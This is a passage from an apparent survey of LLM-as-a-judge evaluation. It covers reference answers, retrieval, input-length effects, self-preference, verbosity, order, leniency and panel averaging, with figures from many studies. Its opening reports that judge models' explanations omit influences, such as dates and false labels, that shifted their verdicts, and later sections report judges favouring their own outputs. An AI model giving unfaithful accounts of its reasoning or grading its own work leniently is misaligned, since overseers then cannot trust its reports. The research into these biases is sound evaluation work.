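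Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their explanations, although the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. When the same models compared stories, they mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of explanations, but their choices shifted almost as much.

An explanation can leave out an influence and still be true in what it does say. *The Judge Who Never Admits* asked for a brief explanation, which may give some of the real reasons and omit others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it, so counting mentions can make explanations look more faithful than they are.

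Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two paraphrases of the same summary. False labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program. When the researchers revealed the supposedly true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Asking them to reason through criteria such as accuracy and fluency made almost no difference. Requiring evidence before the verdict may limit such influences.

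But when the models first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes, they changed just 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Without labels, they declared most pairs a tie, which is a sensible answer for two paraphrases. The method might therefore help less with texts that differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and did not report confidence intervals.

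An error report already puts quotations before the score. But an ordinary judge's score can still depend on other things, which may be why editing the error list so often had no effect.

### Does asking for explanations improve the judgment?

Researchers often ask for explanations in the hope that writing them will help the model judge better. For error reports, the direct evidence suggests little benefit. When Kasner and colleagues stopped asking for explanations, F1 rose by 0.02 for Llama 3.3 and fell by 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1. With only 84 texts, such small differences may be due to chance.

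Studies of scores and choices between texts disagree:

- *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models were more accurate and less easily biased with it on, even compared with versions that had examples or detailed criteria instead.
- Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that step-by-step reasoning added very little when the prompt contained clear criteria.
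- *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that removing the reasoning often improved scores. After reasoning, a model tends to put nearly all its probability on one score. Without it, the probabilities are more spread out, and their average can express a judgment between two grades.
- Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Reducing their reasoning effort from medium to low did not affect accuracy. But the models only had to compare answers with a correct answer in the prompt, and they were right 96.5% of the time on average, so extra reasoning could hardly have helped.

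The studies disagree partly because they count different things as reasoning. The Qwen 3 study tested a reasoning mode that the models had learned in training, while Kasner and colleagues removed a short explanation attached to each error. A model that reasons before answering may gain nothing from also writing these explanations. That would fit DeepSeek-R1's result, but Llama 3.3 doesn't reason first and gained nothing either.

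## What does a judge miss when it has no reference?

Suppose the weather forecast ended with "This will be the warmest Wednesday since 2019". The sentence reads well, and a judge can't check the claim against the data. Errors differ in where the evidence against them can be found, so a reference should matter more for some than for others.

| Error | Example | Where the evidence is | Should a reference help? |
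|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | "thunderstorms is" | the text itself | no |
| Checkable against the source | "dry" when the data give rain | the source | a little, if the judge already has the source |
| Needs outside knowledge | a false record, a wrong date, an invalid step in a proof | neither | yes, if the judge lacks the knowledge |

Experiments support the last prediction best. The prediction about source errors needs a correction, because a reference can make the judge's evaluation worse even when the judge has the source.

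### What the source adds

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much a judge depends on the source. In one example, a homeowner asked how much it usually costs to add a storey. A model retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in any of three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

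On 300 answers of this kind, three judges had an F1 of 0.19 to 0.22 without the passages and 0.34 to 0.48 with them. Any judge did better with the passages than every judge did without them, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Without the passages, the judges also marked 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong.

To find out which errors the source helps a judge detect, the researchers sorted 49 error categories by where the evidence lies. Adding the source raised recall by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the text. Part of the fall came from translations out of English, where the researchers suspect that the source drew the judge's attention from language to meaning. That would support hiding the source from the fluency check, as FACET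 does.

These recall figures are less certain than the F1 scores because a language model decided whether each complaint matched a human-marked error. Under a stricter matching rule based on quoted words, giving the judge the source made no significant difference to recall on the answers written from passages.

### When a reference makes the judge worse

Kumar and colleagues then gave a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 632 news-summary sentences, about half of which contained errors. The judge saw the summary alone or with the article, a correct human-written summary, or both. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of faulty sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

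| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.55 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.77 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.62 |

Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article more than doubled its false alarms, probably because two good summaries of an article can select different facts. If a reference forecast gave only the chance of rain, a judge might mark "Wednesday will be warmer" as unsupported, although the data support it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two short summaries because that was easier than searching the long article. They didn't test this explanation, and the experiment covers one judge and one dataset, but two repeats gave nearly the same result.

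The effect reversed on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 when the judge had only the question and the answer it was grading, 0.85 when it also had a passage with the relevant facts, and 0.92 when it had the reference (the correct answer) instead of the passage. Adding the reference to the passage also helped. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats it. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the passage (88% compared with 85%).

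A reference therefore helps most when it settles what a correct text must contain. A short factual answer does this, but a summary doesn't.

### Translation falls in between

A sentence has many good translations, but all of them should convey the same facts. A reference translation is therefore less likely than a reference summary to omit something that a correct text includes. It can also show the meaning of an idiom or a rare word that the judge would misread in the source.

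GemSpanEval was trained on every example twice, once with the reference and once without, so that the same model could be run both ways. The table gives character-level F1, in percent, on WMT's 2024 MQM data.

| GemSpanEval | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reference | 20.9 | 13.1 | 24.7 |
| With reference | 21.8 | 13.7 | 25.3 |

The gains from a reference are consistent but small. In the same tests, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* reports a much larger gain for xCOMET-XXL on Japanese–Chinese, where F1 rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. A reference probably helps more when the evaluator interprets the source less accurately.

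References did not help for every language pair, however. MetricX-25, the team's scoring model, can also work with or without them. References improved its agreement with human scores for English–German and Japanese–Chinese but slightly reduced it for English–Spanish, both for single segments and for whole systems. Most of the English–Spanish translations had no marked errors, so there may have been little for a reference to help detect.

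#### The WMT 2025 results

Lavie and colleagues concluded in the title of their WMT 2025 report that "references still help." Older metrics that use references took the top three places at comparing translations of the same segment. One of them, chrF, only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. These metrics agreed with people on about 55% of pairs, counting ties. Without references, GPT-4.1 agreed on 49% and Claude 4 on 35%. But GPT-4.1 was in the top group at ranking whole translation systems.

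This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of references, because the evaluators differ in other ways. Language models often give many texts almost the same score, which makes individual translations hard to rank. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same pattern in chatbot answers, where ratings from twelve judges without a reference clustered near the top of the scale.

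TASER, a judge based on OpenAI's o3, allows a closer comparison because its developers entered one version with references and one without. On the 14 language pairs with references, the version that used them agreed with people on 54.9% of pairs of translations, and the other on 49.9%. But the first version also led by 52.8% to 49.3% on English–Italian and English–Maasai, where WMT supplied no references. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something other than the references, such as chance or a difference in the prompts.

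Reference quality also matters. In five language pairs, human evaluators ranked the reference above every machine translation. In three others it ranked in the middle, for example between 9th and 11th out of 19 for English–Russian. The older metrics' agreement with people on system rankings was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in the pairs with mediocre references. Several language-model judges that saw no reference scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher in those same pairs, so the drop was probably not due to harder languages.

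These findings are consistent with each other if a reference helps only when it is better than the translations being evaluated. Once half of the systems translate better than the person who wrote the reference, an evaluator that rewards similarity to the reference will penalise some of their improvements. References can therefore help on average even though a judge does better without them in some language pairs.

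### Errors that need outside knowledge

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer to a question it can't answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common chatbot test. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers that received no clear verdict.

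Five of the models then graded the remaining 1,036 answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human answer as the reference. The human grades also showed which questions each judge had answered correctly. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between the judge and the human graders.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
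| GPT-4o | correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge was close to chance on the questions it had answered wrongly. A human reference raised agreement in every row, but by far the most on those questions. (It is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers are correct.)

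A good reference could make up for a weaker judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human references can judge the same answers better than GPT-4o without references. Giving GPT-4o its own answers as references doesn't remove its weakness, since its kappa was only 0.13 where those answers were wrong.

The human graders saw the same references, which probably makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it is. The models are also old. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and a current model would probably answer more of them, so there would be fewer it couldn't judge. But the problem would remain for questions at the limit of a model's ability, where a correct answer is also hardest to get.

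Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and also found that they accepted too many wrong answers without a reference. When a reference was added, the changes in verdict generally agreed with human judgments, so the references mostly corrected mistakes. In the most extreme case, adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts.

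*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) examined 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. With the correct answer in the prompt, Qwen3-14B accepted 10% of the wrong answers and rejected 17% of the right ones. Without the correct answer, neither this model nor one with 8 billion parameters could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

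None of these three studies had the judge mark error spans. But a judge that accepts a wrong answer is unlikely to report the error in it, however well the prompt defines the error types.

### Wrong and incomplete references

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited human references to reach a false conclusion, then tested judges with them on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The judges' average kappa was 0.21 with the wrong reference, 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with the correct one. Judges sometimes identified the reference as wrong and still graded the answer correctly.

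The same independence is harmful when the reference is right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges can disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. A judge given a correct reference may therefore still reach the wrong verdict when what it learned is wrong, which is when the reference would be most useful.

More predictably, a judge may reject correct answers when a question has several and the reference lists only one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based verdicts on 624 answers with human ones. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error.

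### Cultural errors

For some texts, no reference could settle what is wrong. A story set in Bangladesh might place its hero in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Using a Bangladeshi author's story as the reference wouldn't reveal this error, since that story might have no such scene.

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges find errors like this. It uses 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that language models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two language models marked errors in each text. The researchers kept an error only if the native speakers who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 spans.

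The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51, and GPT-5.5 had 0.50. A reported span counted as a match if the words it shared with the human span made up at least 20% of all the words in the two spans. The table shows the range of recall for the six best judges.

| Error type | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 0.36–0.72 |
| Wrong facts about a culture | 0.38–0.69 |
| Wrong associations, such as jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it suggests funerals | 0.25–0.55 |
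| Cultural concepts used too broadly or too narrowly | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing cultural context | 0.19–0.31 |

Judges did best on errors that are visible in the text or that they could look up, and worst on errors that depend on unwritten expectations. The overall results may overstate how well Gemini and GPT did, because earlier versions of both had helped find the errors. When only errors that people had found are counted, no judge's recall was above 0.48.

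Adding definitions and examples of the error types to the prompt raised Gemma 4's recall from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%. Such instructions can help the model use what it has learned about Indonesian funerals, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks.

### Substitutes for a reference

#### Retrieved documents

A judge can search for evidence instead of relying on a reference, which works well for facts that somebody has written down. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* looked at 26 answers that were correct but did not match their references. Judges given only the references scored them 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

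Retrieval worked badly for cultural errors. When *JuICE* checked the claims in each text against retrieved sources, F1 was only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Even an accurate document may be irrelevant to the claim. One text stated that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles. Korean annotators marked this as an error, but an automated check accepted it because it seemed to fit the documented fact that Korean garlic bread is often sweet.

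The search also has to find the right document. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source of a different answer, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Extra documents did less damage, since adding up to ten irrelevant ones to the right source lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall.

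#### The judge's own answer

A judge can also solve the task first and use its solution as the reference. This may help when the solution is right, but if a gap in the judge's knowledge makes the solution wrong, the judge grades the text against a wrong reference.

*No Free Labels* includes a finance question about how a two-year telephone lease affects the accounts after nine months. The customer pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct expense is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the total cost. Suppose the writer confuses the expense with the payment and answers $3,000. If the judge makes the same mistake, it will accept that answer, and it will also mark $7,875 as an error if another writer gives it. Two models with similar training may well share such a misunderstanding, so using a different model as the judge reduces the risk only if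 it makes different mistakes.

The effect appears in an easier version of the grading task, where judges picked the correct answer from a pair. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with a human reference.

A judge may do something similar without instructions to solve the task. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge without the relevant facts flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject others. (The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain part of the change.)

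#### Model-written references that a person has checked

A person can check a model's answer before the judge uses it as a reference. In *No Free Labels*, judges given GPT-4o answers that people had verified reached an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 without any. The check is necessary even for established tests. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 references for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

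## Which biases distort error reports?

A bias is a systematic change in a judge's verdicts caused by something other than the quality of the text. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many texts, but a bias pushes the verdicts in the same direction.

To measure a bias, researchers change only the suspected feature and compare the verdicts. For example, a judge could check a two-day weather forecast on its own and then as part of a month of forecasts. If the judge reports "dry" as an error only the first time, the length of the input has affected the verdict. Authorship is harder to test, because changing the author also changes the text.

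Most research on bias concerns scores or choices between two texts, so its findings may not carry over to error reports.

| Possible bias | How to test it | Evidence for error reports |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Judge the same text whole and in pieces | Clear effect |
| Preference for own output | Compare the judge's texts with equally good ones by others | Unclear; shown for scores, choices and yes-or-no criteria |
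| Verbosity | Add harmless padding | None; shown for choices |
| Order | Swap two texts in the prompt | No significant effect; shown for choices |
| Over-reporting and leniency | Count false alarms and accepted mistakes | Both occur |

### Input length

In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet report errors in the same translations at three input lengths. The models received single segments (averaging 103 tokens for source and translation together), whole documents (507 tokens) or random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The translations came from WMT's 2024 MQM data in three language pairs.

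The models found far fewer errors in longer inputs. If length had no effect, they would find as many errors in a whole document as in its segments combined. On English–German documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reports on whole documents averaged about 300 tokens, while its reports on the separate segments added up to about 1,000. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became worse at ranking translation systems when inputs were longer.

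The models may have learned to keep their answers short. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of the answers had fewer than 516 tokens, too few to list every error in a long document.

Domhan and Zhu tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result on long inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations of similar length to the text | Slightly more errors found, but ranking still got worse | Longer prompts |
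| Asking for an overall score as well | No improvement on its own | Very little |
| Judging one sentence at a time, with the whole document in the prompt | Steadier error counts and a better match with human error spans | One call per sentence |
| Training GPT-4o on annotated texts of all three lengths | Steady error counts and accurate ranking | 43,307 annotated examples and the training itself |

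Longer inputs must have made the judge miss real errors, because it found more errors that matched the human annotation when it checked one sentence at a time. The judge had the same context with both methods, so the difference cannot be due to extra context preventing false alarms.

Providers can store and reuse the processed text, which lowers the cost of repeating the document in every call. A more serious drawback is that the judge can't report a missing sentence, since the translation has no sentence there to check. Domhan and Zhu recommend the trained model where missing sentences matter. On segments and documents, that model reported fewer errors than the other methods but still ranked systems well, so accurate ranking doesn't require a long list of errors.

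The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may write longer reports. A developer can check this without human annotation by having a model judge some documents both whole and in pieces. Until then, comparing error counts for texts of different lengths is risky, because the longer texts may look better than they are.

### Preference for a judge's own output

A judge that gives its own forecasts higher scores than another model's may be biased, or its forecasts may be better. Comparing its scores with human ones doesn't show which is true, since the judge may score every text higher than people do.

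In all twelve test conditions of *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a judge that lists translation errors scored the system's translations 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a second judge did. The study calls this self-preference, but a generally lenient judge would produce the same gap.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these explanations with a regression, a formula fitted to many scores at once. In simplified form, it is:

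judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s* (if the judge wrote the text) + *f* (if a related model wrote it)

The term *a* measures the judge's general leniency, and *b* measures how closely its scores follow human scores. Self-preference, *s*, is the bonus the judge gives its own texts after accounting for *a* and *b*, and *f* is the bonus for texts by models from the same family. For example, if *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, and two texts each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own text and 0.40 to an unrelated model's.

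In one study, nine models answered questions and summarised articles, producing 5,364 texts. Three trained people and all nine models scored each text on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts, while Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low. GPT and Claude models also favoured texts from other models in their own families.

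The bonuses were small, but the models' scores were also close together. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the bonus.

Once the researchers have estimated the bonus, they can subtract it from new scores. Estimating it requires human scores for a sample of texts. If those scores are noisy, the regression underestimates *b*, and when the judge's own texts really are better, part of their higher quality is mistaken for self-preference. Agreement among the human annotators was low (an average alpha of 0.28), but the results were similar when scores from other model families replaced the human ones.

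Newer models don't all strongly favour output from their own family. *M-GATE* (2026) used small GPT, Claude and Gemini models to score translations, and compared each judge's scores with the average of the other two. Only the Gemini judge clearly favoured its own family.

### Do explicit criteria remove self-preference?

Asking a model to report errors is more specific than asking it for a score, which might reduce favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a similar format, in which judges decide whether a text meets each criterion on a list. Twelve models served as both writers and judges.

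In two of the three experiments, a program could determine the correct verdict. One used instructions such as "no commas", and the other checked whether code passed certain tests. The third used doctors' criteria for medical advice and took the majority vote of five models as the reference.

The researchers looked only at criteria that a text had failed and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed them. They then divided the rate for the judge's own texts by the rate for texts from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For example, if a judge wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own texts and 20% in unrelated models' texts, the ratio is 1.5.

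| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Objective criteria therefore don't remove the bias. The ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges on code, but for only two on instructions, so the evidence there is weaker. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less worrying because 97% of its verdicts on code were correct.

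GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but 0 in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

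In the medical test, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, after allowing for its general leniency. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults than for those that describe strengths. An error report lists faults, so judges may also list too few errors in their own texts, but the study did not test this.

The judges may favour texts they recognise. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for texts that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. *FiRE* (2026), a study of choices between translations, suggests instead that models favour wording familiar from their training. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference on code when they compared only texts that were highly predictable to the judge.

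More reasoning didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on instructions rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low reasoning effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. High effort gave nearly the same results as low effort.

#### Criteria for a single text

Criteria seem to help more when a person writes them for one specific text. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 inputs that are hard to translate, each with rules describing likely mistakes. In one English sentence, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so they must be men. The rule for Czech is that the translation must not use *sestra*, a word for a female nurse. A model that misses this clue when translating may also miss it when judging, but the rule identifies the word to check for.

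The researchers measured how much higher each judge ranked its own translations than the other judges did, as a percentage of the number of models. Gemma 4's figure was 27.6% when it judged general quality and 8.9% when it checked the rules. GPT-5.4 Mini's figures were 14.7% and 8.5%. Part of the drop may come from the format, because a pass-or-fail result limits favouritism more than a score does.

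The rules are cheap to use, at about $1 per 1,000 checks, but writing them takes effort. Contributors tried an average of ten inputs for each one they submitted, and reviewers usually rejected rules written by models as too general. This effort makes sense for a test set that many developers will reuse, but it doesn't help a judge find unexpected errors in a new text.

A simpler remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family than the text generator. This needs no extra resources if an equally good judge is available. But most developers now compare generators from several families, so no single judge is unrelated to all of them.

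### Style and verbosity

Early LLM judges could rate a long answer with false statements above a short, correct one. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used GPT-4 to write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 questions, then edited them by hand. Each version was about 50 or 100 words long and contained factual errors, language errors or neither. GPT-4, Claude 1 and human annotators compared the versions in pairs.

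The table shows the results as *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which a higher rating means more wins. Experts judged only a small sample of the pairs.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1482 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1029 | 970 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1206 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 861 | 892 | 1025 |
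| Grammar errors, long | 771 | 1108 | 1015 |

GPT-4's ratings imply that it would prefer a long answer with several minor factual errors to a short, correct one about 65% of the time. GPT-4 also rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Crowdworkers preferred longer answers too, and the instructions encouraged this by listing level of detail as a criterion.

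Wu and Aji's remedy was to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which made GPT-4 better at penalising factual errors but requires three judgments instead of one. An error report that gives each error a type and a severity already makes this distinction, as long as the severity grades are sound.

Padding influences stronger judges less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a harmless, generic passage to answers and measured the effect on judges' choices. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

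A judge that gives longer texts higher scores isn't necessarily biased, because longer texts may be more complete. In the data that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected, the judges' scores rose with length, but this link almost disappeared after accounting for human scores. This shows that the judges favored length no more than people did, though people may be biased too.

None of these studies used error reports, where padding could have the opposite effect. More words give a judge more places to find errors, and the total penalty usually grows with length. Padding might still help a text if it made the input so long that the judge started to miss errors.

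### Order of presentation

When a judge chooses between two texts, swapping their order can change its choice. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this happened in 32% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B and in 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. The more accurate judges generally changed their choices less often.

Popov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the ORBIT study by swapping the order of the two translations in prompts that asked for an error report on each. The swap made no statistically significant difference.

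Error reports may be less sensitive to order because the judge doesn't have to pick a winner. But individual reports may still have changed. If swapping the texts adds an error to some reports and removes one from others, the average may hardly move. The test also had only 300 pairs, so it could have missed a small effect.

When a judge chooses between two texts, the usual remedy for order bias is to run it with the texts in both orders. Pombal and colleagues declared a tie if the two runs gave different winners. This method doubles the number of calls and can produce many ties between similar texts. For error reports, a developer can avoid order bias by judging each text in a separate call, though in the ORBIT study this made some models worse at ranking translations.

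### Over-reporting and leniency

A request to find errors suggests that there are some, and the rest of the prompt can strengthen this impression. For example, the three demonstrations in GEMBA-MQM all contain several errors, so the prompt has no example of an empty report. A model that finds no clear error may then report a matter of taste or even a correct passage. Domhan and Zhu's prompt instructs the model to include "no spans that do not contain errors".

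Asking a model to add errors it missed lowers the precision of its report. When Popov and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to do this with its own report, the changes in recall and precision imply that only about a fifth of the added errors matched the linguists' annotations, compared with almost half of the original ones.

The number of errors reported depends on the model as well as the prompt. With the same prompt, Kimi K2 reported an average of 3.5 errors per translation, less than a third as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. Allowing an empty report and including an error-free demonstration have almost no drawbacks, but their separate effects are unknown. Adding a second call that could both edit and add to the report was hardly better than using a single call.

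#### Accepting too much

Judges often make the opposite mistake when deciding whether something is acceptable: they are too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that most of the models it tested tended to accept an answer when they failed to apply the grading criteria properly.

Translation judges can also be too generous. Zouhar and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's translations passed all the rules for only 28% to 36% of the inputs, depending on which of six models checked them. The same models gave these translations average scores of 76 to 90 out of 100 for general quality. Five of the six scored them higher than the human translations, which almost always passed the rules.

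In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied leniency towards error reports themselves. Models pointed out problems and suggested corrections in 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of the comments valid. The invalid comments gave wrong advice or referred to code that didn't exist.

Fourteen models then judged the same comments. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%), but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. A second model used to remove false alarms from an error report is therefore likely to leave many of them in.

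Overall accuracy can be high despite this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 such comments, accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. It rejects about 19 of the 75 invalid comments but also 37 valid ones, so only about a third of its rejections are correct.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that both models and crowdworkers had difficulty identifying rare bad texts, though the models did better overall. Panels of cheap models agreed less with developers' careful judgments than panels of the strongest models did, so saving money on judges can cancel the benefit of using a panel.

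One remedy for leniency is a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if a few judges object. Jain and colleagues found that a veto by four of fourteen models rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. The veto still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. It requires fourteen calls per comment, and human labels to choose the number of votes. A statistical correction worked better for estimating how often a model's feedback was valid, but it also needs human labels. Labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 hours.

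### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Using several judges is the most common remedy for bias. The average of their scores can be written as:

average score = true quality + shared bias + average individual bias + average random error

Adding judges reduces random error. Individual biases can also cancel out, for example when one judge favours GPT's texts and another favours Claude's. But if every judge scores a text 5 points too high, the average will also be 5 points too high.

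A mixed panel helps with self-preference because each judge favours different texts. Pombal and colleagues had one judge from each of five model families vote on every criterion. On code, the ratio for GPT-5's texts fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel, and it also fell for most of the other panel members. On instructions, none of the changes were significant.

Some bias remained, partly because the judges made the same mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that every text had failed, the five judges still agreed more than chance would predict. The correct verdict was always "failed", so any agreement to pass a text was a shared error.

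A majority vote can increase a shared bias. Suppose three judges each have a 25% chance of rejecting an invalid comment. If their decisions are independent, at least two will reject it only 16% of the time. This may be why the majority vote in the Python study did worse than the best single judge at rejecting invalid comments.

Repeating the same judge helps even less. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated runs at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The standard formula for the number of independent judgments that *K* correlated ones are worth is

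*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.7 between runs, five runs are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. Going from one run of Qwen3-1.7B to five raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that adding a second judge reduced bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings the most, and that each further judge, up to five, reduced it less than the one before. Panels that varied the prompt and other settings as well as the model had less bias than panels that varied only the model.

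All three of Domhan and Zhu's models found fewer errors in long inputs. Merging error reports from several models can recover errors that one model missed, but not errors that all of them missed. Splitting the document addresses the underlying problem of input length, and a developer can do it with a single judge.

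## What does an error report offer that a single score does not?

An error report takes more work to produce than a score, but researchers have claimed that a model scores a text more accurately when it lists the errors first, and that people and programs can do more with a list than with a number. Either claim could be true without the other, since a list might improve the score even if nobody reads it, or help an editor without improving the score.

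### The same model with different prompts

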